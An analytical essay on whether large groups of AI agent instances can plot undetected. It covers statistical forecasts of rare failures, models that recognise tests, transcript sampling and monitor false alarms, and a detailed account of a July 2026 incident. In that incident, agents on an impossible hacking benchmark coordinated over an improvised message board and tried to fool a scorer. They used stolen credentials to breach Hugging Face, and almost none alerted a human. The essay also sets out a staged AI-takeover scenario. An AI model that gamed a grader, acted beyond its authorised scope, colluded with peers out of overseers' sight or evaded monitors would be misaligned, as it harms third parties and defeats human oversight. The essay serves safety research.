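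A plot might also be a kind of failure that nobody thought to test for. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next output will contain a new type of failure. They build on the 1953 Good-Turing estimator, which divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 12 types of failure each appear exactly once in 10,000 transcripts, the next transcript has about a 0.12% chance of containing a new type.

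Developers tend to check results as they come in and stop when the results look good enough. This makes an ordinary 95% limit too optimistic, because each check is another chance to stop during a lucky run. Li and Hays's team derived a limit that stays valid however often the developer checks, and tested it on records of real coding agents. Someone must still recognise each failure, although a cheaper automated judge can do part of that work.

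### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

A model that passes a test may have come close to failing it. Because a model draws its words at random, a question it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to predict failures that have not happened yet.

Researchers start from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that one response to it will show the behaviour in question. They can estimate this probability by sampling many responses to the same query. If the behaviour is producing one particular sentence, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even when the result is too small to measure by sampling.

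Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The more queries people send, the higher the highest of these is likely to be, and the method forecasts how fast it rises:

1. Calculate the elicitation probability *p* of every test query.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
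4. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The line implies that each tenfold increase in queries divides −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose that in 1,000 test queries, the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest 0.1% of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves from the first group to the second, so the forecast halves it again for each further tenfold increase. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 10⁻², and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10⁻¹. A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failures.

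#### Dangerous substances

Most of the experiments were about misuse. Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries designed to draw out harmful information about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They calculated how likely four models (two versions of Claude and their base models) were to produce a particular harmful answer. They then made forecasts from small sets of queries and checked those forecasts against much larger sets.

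The next table gives the average error of these forecasts as a factor, so a tenfold error means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Quantity forecast | Error of the straight-line method | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | about 50-fold | about 235-fold |
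| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | about 6-fold | about 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one response per query | about 20-fold | about 330-fold |

The most quoted result is about forecasting the highest elicitation probability. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast this probability for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations they tried, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and releases of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% were.

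If 72% of forecasts were off by a factor of ten or less and the average error was still about 50-fold, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these large errors must have involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasting too high is better than forecasting too low, because a low forecast gives the developer false confidence.

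#### Power-seeking and self-preservation

A smaller experiment covered the behaviours closest to a plot. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up as, for example, a medical or sales assistant. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible answers. In the misaligned answer, the model would gain power, avoid being switched off or copy its weights elsewhere.

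On single questions, the forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average. When no test prompt had raised that probability above one half, the average error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The forecast was therefore only modestly better when the tests had found nothing, which is when a developer needs it most. A model's answer to a two-option question may also differ from what it does with real tools and several hours to work.

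The researchers never forecast for more than about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean generating them all. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, but after release people will use the model in ways the developer didn't anticipate.

### What later studies found about the forecasts

The straight line describes only the kinds of input that the tests contain. The main experiment in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows what happens when a rare kind is missing. The researchers told a model to keep a password secret and then tried to extract it. About 0.3% of their prompts were attacks optimised by computer. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks. A later set of 891 usually contained at least one, and that set was far more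 dangerous than the line predicted.

The same thing happened with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages that the compilers of a public chat collection had marked as toxic, and forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen because its error was large, the forecast from 250 test prompts was about 60 times too low for the next 2,050.

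Their remedy is to train the model until its failures follow the line. In the password experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. But the training can also make a model more predictable by making it worse: without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers therefore blocked training signals that would have raised a risk score. They have tried the method only on models much smaller than the leading ones.

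*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports more reliable forecasts, using 309 harmful requests, each paraphrased 25 ways. Estimates from a random 30% of these 7,725 queries predicted the risk in the other 70% well. But this was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts paraphrases of nearly every request in both groups.

Another approach steers the search towards rare failures while tracking how rare they are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks a small probability into a chain of larger ones. A researcher might keep the tenth of prompts that produce the most extreme responses, generate variations on them, keep the most extreme tenth again, and so on. Five steps reach a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000. Direct sampling would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance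 of seeing that behaviour once, whereas this method worked with as few as 200 evaluations.

Eshra and colleagues applied the method to excessively long and repetitive responses, and caution that their artificial prompts do not show how often real users would get such responses. The method also needs a measure of how close each response comes to the failure. Length is easy to measure, but it is much less clear how to measure how close an instance came to joining a plot.

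### When tests differ from real work

According to Kaur, trusting a test result requires a large enough sample, test tasks that are representative of real ones, and a model that passes because it is safe rather than because it has learned to pass. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that statistical certificates for agents depend on assumptions that the audits do not test.

OpenAI has tried to meet the first condition by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an older model, cut them off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They then measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the replies and compared those rates with the rates after release.

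When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. Its predictions of exact rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the true figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences between their simulated environment and the real one.

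Even this method misses very rare failures. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new type of misbehaviour once it had appeared ten times. To be almost certain of appearing that often, a type must be common enough to appear 20 times on average. With about 700,000 real replies to examine, they could therefore expect to find only types that occurred in at least 0.003% of replies, or roughly one in 35,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

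#### Models that recognise a test

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the traditional tests in every group and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Many tests had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

A clean result could be much weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 98.9% of 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 33 or so show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. By the rule of three, 33 clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 counted.

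That is a worst case, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working. In 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test cases, depending on the group, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. But written reasoning may not reveal every case in which a model recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it examined had internal signals that distinguished tests from other situations, and that these signals did not always match what the model wrote.

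Replayed conversations raise less suspicion. On all three measures that Williams and colleagues used, the rate of test awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. Agents are harder to replay because they change files and contact other computers. The team had another model imitate the responses of the agents' tools, using 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's own agents. When the imitating model had access to the original code and past tool responses, a model asked to tell which record was real did no better than chance. A plot among many instances would be harder still to simulate, because each instance's situation depends on what the others have done.

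### Reading a sample of transcripts

Once a model is in use, its transcripts show what it does in real situations, but people can read only a small share of them. If a developer reads a random 1% of transcripts and one of them is bad, the chance of finding it is 1%. If *k* are bad, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

If a developer reads a random 1% of transcripts, the chance of reading at least one bad transcript is about 10% if there are ten and 95% if there are 300. To have a 95% chance with only ten, the developer would have to read about 26% of all transcripts.

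A clean audit can only put an upper limit on the number of bad transcripts. If reviewers read 10,000 transcripts out of a million and find no bad ones, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.03%, or about 300 bad transcripts in the million. This assumes that the reviewers recognise every bad transcript they read. If they recognise only half, the limit rises to about 600.

The chance of finding a bad transcript also depends on how the developer picks the sample. Suppose all 300 bad transcripts come from one project. If reviewers pick 1% of projects and read everything in them, they have a 1% chance of picking that project. Spreading the same amount of reading across all projects gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad transcript.

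Reviewers can do better if they know roughly where to look. Imagine that 5% of a million transcripts come from agents that work on security software, and that these contain five of the ten bad ones. If reviewers chose all 10,000 of the transcripts they can read from that group, they would read a fifth of it and have a 67% chance of finding at least one bad transcript, compared with 10% for a random sample of the full million. They would find none if all ten were elsewhere, so a developer has reason to have reviewers read some transcripts chosen at random from the full set.

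### When most alarms are false

A monitoring program can read every transcript, which removes the sampling problem, but most of its alarms can be false when bad transcripts are rare. Suppose ten in a million transcripts are bad, and the program detects 90% of the bad ones (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones (its false-alarm rate). It raises about nine real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 0.9% of its alarms are real.

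The monitor is quite accurate, but as with false confessions, harmless cases outnumber real ones, here by 100,000 to one. If 1,000 of the million transcripts were bad, the same monitor would raise 900 real alarms and 999 false ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be real.

At ten minutes per alarm, a person would need about 168 hours, or more than four working weeks, to check all 1,009. A reviewer who checked them in random order would reach the first real one after about 100 alarms on average. By then, the reviewer would have spent two working days dismissing harmless cases and might well dismiss the real one too.

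A false-alarm rate of 0.1% may also be hard to achieve. GPT-5.2 mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. That was a different task, but a misconduct monitor with the same false-alarm rate would raise about 54,000 false alarms in a million transcripts. Long transcripts make the problem worse. Anthropic's online monitor blocks about one in 47,000 decisions. Even at that rate, a transcript with 1,000 decisions would have about a 2% chance of containing a block if the blocks were spread evenly.

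A developer can set the monitor to flag fewer transcripts. Suppose this lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.01% but also lowers the sensitivity to 60%. For a plot with ten bad transcripts, the monitor would then raise six real alarms and 100 false ones, which a person could check in about 18 hours. The change is worthwhile in this case because the chance of missing all ten is only about 0.01% if the misses are independent. If there is only one bad transcript, however, the chance of missing it rises from 10% to 40%.

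#### Linking related alarms

Reviewers can sort out false alarms more easily if they group alarms by project. Suppose the million transcripts come from 10,000 projects with 100 transcripts each, and the 1,000 false alarms fall at random. An average project then has 0.1 false alarms, and only one or two projects would have three or more. The chance that any project has five or more is below one in a thousand. If the nine real alarms all come from one project, that project stands out, and a reviewer can start there instead of working through all 1,009 alarms.

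In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, so a cluster does not prove there is a plot. A confusing tool, for example, might trigger 20 false alarms in one project. But one explanation may account for all of them, which saves the reviewer most of the work. Grouping alarms also makes a real plot easier to recognise, because people may need to see several odd actions together before they notice it.

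If members of a plot work on different projects, reviewers need something else that links their transcripts, such as a shared file or account. One confirmed case can reveal that link. A program can then search for every transcript that mentions the file or account, which produces far fewer false alarms than searching for anything suspicious. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research had a similar advantage when they searched transcripts from the July 2026 incident, because they already knew an attack had taken place.

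All of these searches depend on the failure leaving a trace. If an instance's part in a plot was to do nothing, or to make a change that looks like ordinary work, its transcript may contain nothing that a reader would recognise as wrong. The chance of identifying that transcript is then zero, whether reviewers read 1% of the transcripts or all of them.

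## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, all stored on OpenAI's own computers. Yet OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended. The incident is the fullest test so far of the claim that a careless or defecting member will expose a large plot, because investigators could later read what the members wrote and compare it with what people noticed at the time.

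### How the investigators worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

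The evidence grew with each visit. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts that it had selected, and soon raised the number to about 285. The researchers tested this set by taking 15 random messages about the attack and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found a match for only three messages. OpenAI later ran a larger check and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The researchers then repeated the test with 100 random messages and believed they had found a match for 99.

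Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team left most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers could check only part of it. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, helped to investigate it. The researchers found that these analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers noticed no case of an analyst lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed one. Their counts of rare behaviour,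 such as agents thinking of telling a human, are therefore estimates.

The agents had also altered small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, in tests that were easy to spot, and the researchers could not rule out alterations they had missed.

### From a request for help to an attack

From 7 July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. In each task, the agent must use a specific weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness does not lead to the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of the programs.

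OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that other agents were fetching software from the same internal store, and it left a request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board, although OpenAI had never intended them to communicate.

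The agents on the board soon divided up the work. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent began handing out work. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to it. The agents also named owners for shared files, told one another to hold off, and vetoed plans. Of the kinds of plot described earlier, this one most resembles a human conspiracy.

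The agents wanted a passing score on tasks they could not solve. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts for cheating. They spent days trying to fool that scorer. OpenAI did not run such a check, so they could have received full marks by handing in the flags.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, because the agents hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face login details that users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. The next day, agents broke into the company's servers. By that afternoon, most of the agents then active on the board were taking part, about 700 in all. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded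 four private collections of its code.

Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all the leading coordinators of the attack. The researchers could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Whether anyone refused or told

If one unwilling member can expose a plot, hundreds of agents could have exposed this one. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly.

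At most about 53 of these agents stayed out, and few of them seem to have done so on principle. The researchers describe one agent that saw that another had probably uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face, recognised this as an attack and declined to take any part. Others may have stayed out because they were busy with a different project or had nearly finished.

The researchers searched some transcripts for signs that agents knew the attack was out of bounds. Agents in these transcripts often wrote that their instructions did not cover Hugging Face's systems, so ignorance does not explain why so many joined. One acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Scruples sometimes limited what an agent would do. One chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen access. Another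 found an email account it could have used to ask a researcher for private data. It asked the board for consent and dropped the idea when another agent, which had probably taken part in the attack itself, objected.

These agents took their doubts to one another. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. The researchers give three reasons, based on an AI analyst's reading of these few cases:

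- Some agents decided that reporting was not their task.
- Some saw no easy way to do it. One noted that there was no user to tell, and none of them looked for another route.
- Some reported to the message board instead, as if it were a proper authority. One found a private key in some logs and called on the other agents for urgent containment.

The lack of an easy way to report problems strengthens the case for giving agents a clear channel for doing so, even in tests meant to run without people.

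#### How much the silence proves

If each of the 700 attackers had had an independent 0.5% chance of telling a human, all of them would have kept silent only about 3% of the time. Their silence would suggest a lower chance if they were independent, but most ran on the same model, had similar tasks and read the same board. In the earlier example of correlated copies, 1,000 instances provided about as many chances of a slip as 47 independent ones. If the 700 attackers provided as many chances as 40 independent agents, their silence would be consistent with each having up to about a 7% chance of telling, and it is even weaker evidence about agents with a reporting tool.

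OpenAI's own analysis shows that the agents' behaviour depended strongly on their circumstances. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests. These made up 22% of the collection but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they were allowed to reason for longer.

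The copies behaved quite differently until they found the board, and much more alike afterwards. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used it, because an agent needed an impossible task, enough time and some luck to find it. But a message from another agent was enough for an agent to join the attack. An estimate based on agents working alone would have greatly overstated how independently the same agents would act once they could talk to each other.

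#### Why they had little reason to defect

Most attackers expected to gain something. An AI analyst tagged the motives of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in information about the scorer, 25 had received an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these tags closely, but the tags fit the general picture. An agent that wanted the stolen information had a reason to let the attack continue.

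Some agents even gave up their own chances of passing their tasks. The board needed volunteers for experiments that could end a volunteer's run or make its task impossible to pass. Coordinators sent recruiters to find agents with little time left. One agent hesitated, then agreed, reasoning that the information would help many others.

An agent willing to sacrifice its own score for its peers would be harder than a cartel member to tempt with a reward for informing on the group. But the sacrifices may have been smaller than they look. Several volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing, and one reasoned that its "own utility" might be near zero. If an agent had little to lose, its sacrifice doesn't show how it would respond to a valuable offer.

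### Careless members

The agents made many mistakes in front of one another. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name and set off an action nobody had intended. Several triggered false alarms on the board and apologised. One told the others to prepare for an event it had predicted from almost no data, and the event did not happen when expected.

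The agents made all these mistakes in writing, in a place that OpenAI controlled, but none exposed the plot. Other agents read the mistakes, corrected them and carried on. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have been following the board during the attack. If each of the 70,000 messages and files had independently had a one in 1,000 chance of alerting someone who understood it, about 70 would have done so, and the chance that none would was effectively zero. Instead, the chance of an alert was close to zero for all the messages at once, apparently because nobody was following the board.

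As the sloppiness argument predicts, the agents wasted effort on duplicated work, quarrels and wrong theories, and by 13 July they had still not found a general way to fool the scorer. Their carelessness may have kept them from succeeding, but it did not expose them.

At least one agent considered keeping a method off the board, apparently because it worried that someone might notice and close the gap if the whole group started using it.

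### What people noticed, and when

The agents had a board before the one of 8 July. In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package store asking whether others had it, and more agents found the note and added their own. Before the attack, OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening. The following dates come from its technical report.

| Date | What people noticed | What followed |
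|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet against the rules | Agents continued to use the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4 to 5 July | The agents' traffic made the package store unavailable, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI replaced the store and closed the weaknesses it had found |
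| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alarm about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored | The two companies compared evidence and found that they were probably investigating the same incident |

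Fifty-five days passed between the first observation and the link with Hugging Face. There were many slips, and people detected some of them well before the attack, but exposure came too late to prevent it.

The alarm of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, is the most damaging to the exposure argument. The responders established that agents in an evaluation were cooperating without authorisation, using the package store both as an improvised message board and as a route into the rest of the network, but they let the run continue. A more sensitive monitor or a confession from an agent would have told them little they did not already know.

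OpenAI does not explain in detail why the on-call staff gave that advice. One likely reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, so staff can mistake an attack on the wrong target for overeager work on the assigned task. The same scanning would have looked much stranger from an agent assigned to tidy a spreadsheet. OpenAI also acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which can leave it unclear who should respond.

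#### Repairing the store but not the cause

The simple formula leaves out one way a plot can be discovered, which the outage of 4 July shows. The combined traffic of many agents, rather than one careless agent, overloaded a system they all needed, and the outage led people to investigate. A large plot can produce this kind of signal even if every member is careful, because the members share computers, networks and storage.

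The people who investigated treated what they found mainly as a security fault. They took the damaged store offline, cancelled the agents' login details and reported the weakness to the software's maker. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise at the time that the message board existed or that the messages mattered. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents had found a new way to leave one another messages in the replacement store.

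Training was part of the cause. OpenAI had trained the internal research model during the weeks the earlier board existed, and its later review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. Wiping the store erased the messages but left that tendency in the weights, so each new instance could rediscover the idea without having seen the old board.

If responders had asked why agents were communicating as well as how, they might have looked for impossible tasks or changed the model before restarting the tests. This is easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

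#### How the attack finally came out

An alarm about a later episode led OpenAI to the truth about the Hugging Face incident. On 19 July, agents were breaking into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and nothing at first connected this with Hugging Face. Responders found the link the next day while tracing stored files. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the login details they found, and had come across the name of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation.

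If every agent had stopped on 13 July, that alarm would not have sounded. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack to OpenAI through the name of the store, though perhaps more slowly. Its records could have exposed the agents even if OpenAI had read nothing. If a plot stayed inside the developer's own systems, no outside organization would have such records.

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes the attack as undetected. That fairly describes OpenAI's position during the attack, but Hugging Face noticed enough to shut the agents out, and OpenAI staff had seen the earlier boards. The failure was mostly in understanding and response rather than detection.

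### Would the usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues, based on tests it ran after the incident, that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Its filters would have flagged the agents' answers to ExploitGym tasks. A second model, which reviews risky commands in the coding product Codex before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tried.

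OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary results, when the model ran with Codex's software and standing instructions, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate with the sparse instructions used in research.

OpenAI says that the program it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the claims about safeguards, but they think the cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the actions.

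The tests are still weaker evidence than they sound. OpenAI ran them itself on an incident it had already studied, and it used hindsight to improve its methods for finding this behaviour. An alert a day in advance would have helped only if someone had acted on it that day, and the alarm of 27 June had given responders two weeks. The results also do not show how many false alarms the safeguards would raise.

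The hundredfold reduction describes how one agent behaves during a test, so it doesn't necessarily mean that seven agents would have attacked instead of 700. Most of the 700 joined after others had found a way in, so the number of attackers depended on whether a few agents got the attack started. A large reduction might have prevented the attack altogether, or seven determined agents might have recruited more.

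OpenAI had also left the product safeguards off on purpose. Testing how dangerous a model can be requires removing some safeguards, and many research runs omit them for convenience. A company may therefore have a good chance of catching a plot among its customers' agents but a poor chance of catching one in its own laboratory, where the agents can be more capable and have more time.

### How far this was a plot

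The agents were members of a plot in the sense that they pursued a plan against OpenAI's wishes, which could continue only while people failed to stop it. But they did not behave like conspirators hiding from their developer. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for attempts to deceive people and found only rare and weak examples of reasoning about it. The clearest cases, such as the malicious change with the harmless description, targeted Hugging Face and other victims. Agents thought much more often about getting past automated security checks, usually because a check blocked their next step.

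The agents' main opponent was the imagined scorer. They wrote out their plans in their chains of thought and seemed to assume that the scorer would not read them. Any other agent could find the board where they discussed the attack. Nothing in the transcripts suggests that they wanted to take over OpenAI or free themselves from its control.

This affects the two tests differently. Slips should have been easy to catch in this incident because the group wasn't trying to hide from people. Even so, it operated for weeks, in its various forms, before anyone understood what it was doing. A careful plot in the same poorly watched environment would have left fewer messages and probably less candid reasoning, so it would have had a better chance of staying hidden.

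The incident could make agents seem either less or more likely to report a collective plot than they are. The agents were cheating on a test, and one that would keep quiet about cheating might still report a plan to seize control of its developer, because its training may have given it much stronger objections to such a plan. But the attack was a serious crime by human standards, and although many agents recognised that it was wrong, almost none even thought of telling anyone. Agents that shared a hidden aim would have an additional reason to stay silent.

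The setting was also unusual, since most ordinary tasks are possible and most agents have a user who reads the result. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. That may be true of the attack, but the earlier boards arose during training, in tasks that involved a spreadsheet or a missing database file. The habit of cooperating without permission therefore extended beyond the hacking test, where it did the most damage.

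### What Redwood Research and Cotra make of it

In their report, Greenblatt and the METR researchers do not try to settle how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances. They are less sure of their findings than they would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. Their practical lesson is that developers should let outside researchers in early and give them broad access. The way the evidence grew over three visits supports this, since the first hand-picked transcripts covered less than a third of the activity.

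The findings still startled readers. Platformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought people would have rejected the events as "too on the nose" if someone had published them as a story.

In a personal account of the investigation, Cotra wrote that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, but found more than a thousand working together. OpenAI had by then publicly admitted that its models were responsible, so even after a plot was exposed, an expert could badly underestimate how many members it had.

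Cotra thinks the incident is more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In the takeover she envisions, a group of agents inside an AI company first sets up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies that keep running without the company's knowledge, and tampers with the systems meant to find them. The company keeps building more capable models, which join the group, and gives them more of its work. Governments that have come to depend on the same models might then be unable to resist. In her account, published at the end of August 2026, Cotra expects leading agents to be capable of the first step within about six months.

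The "halfway" figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. It combines things that may not increase together, such as the number of agents, their ambition and their willingness to deceive. Working for days to pass a test shows that an agent is persistent and skilled, but not that it would keep a secret from people for months to gain power.

Cotra agrees that the agents made little effort to hide from people, but thinks they easily could have hidden. If she is right, the next group may leave much less evidence. She fears that this was the last clear warning, and the final chapter of her interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is titled "The clearest warning shot we might ever get".

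Hiding might have hindered the agents more than she suggests. Their board began with one request for help and grew to 1,200 members because any agent that came across it could read it and join. To keep people out, the agents would have had to use a code or approach new members one at a time, and either would have slowed the recruitment that made the attack possible. They would also have had to keep their traffic low enough not to overload the systems they shared. But agents need these precautions only if they expect people to read the board, and in July no people were reading it.

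## What happens after one instance is caught

To stop a plot, a developer that has caught one agent breaking the rules must still recognise that the act was more than an isolated fault, work out which other instances are involved, and stop them in time. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff traced a suspicious scan to cooperating agents but let the run continue. After the alarm of 19 July they took all three steps, although they were still finding versions of the model to shut down ten days later.

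### From one alarm to a shutdown

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, expects a developer to handle a suspicious agent much as a software company handles hackers. He told 80,000 Hours that another AI would review each action an agent proposed. The most suspicious actions would go to a more expensive review, a few of those would reach a person, and the worst would reach the whole safety team. He thinks a team looking closely at an attempt to hack the data centre would easily see that it was no accident. The harder part is getting the case to that team, and on 27 June it went no further than the on-call staff.

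OpenAI has since drawn up stricter rules. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern. If staff can't confirm that the alarm is false within 30 minutes of being paged, they should pause the activity. Unauthorised coordination between agents is now one of the grounds for escalation. These rules would have made it much harder to let the June run continue, but they could also cause many unnecessary pauses. If monitors paged staff about 1,000 false alarms a month and staff could clear 95% of them within half an hour, they would still have to pause something 50 times a month, and they might soon start looking for reasons not to.

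Responders then have to find the other members. In the first hours of 20 July, they disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which few people had been using.

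Finding and shutting down every copy of the attackers' model would still have missed some dangerous agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package store, and used them to make themselves administrators again.

At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator access on several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation within six hours of the alarm on 19 July, but took about four days to shut down the model family. A plot that moved as quickly and had spread beyond the evaluation could have finished before that shutdown.

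### What a caught copy can reveal

A company that catches a human spy learns little about its other employees. Shlegeris guesses that fewer than 1% of Google's staff are spies, so someone who reviews a spy's work is probably honest. By contrast, he expects copies of one model to be either all scheming or all innocent. This makes it risky to have one copy check another, but it also means that catching one scheming copy is strong evidence that the others are scheming too.

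A developer can also investigate a copy in ways that would be impossible with a person:

1. It saves the weights and the transcript up to some point before the misconduct.
2. It restarts the model from that point many times and counts how often the misconduct recurs.
3. It changes one detail, such as a message from another agent, and counts again.
4. It questions the restarted copies separately and compares their answers.

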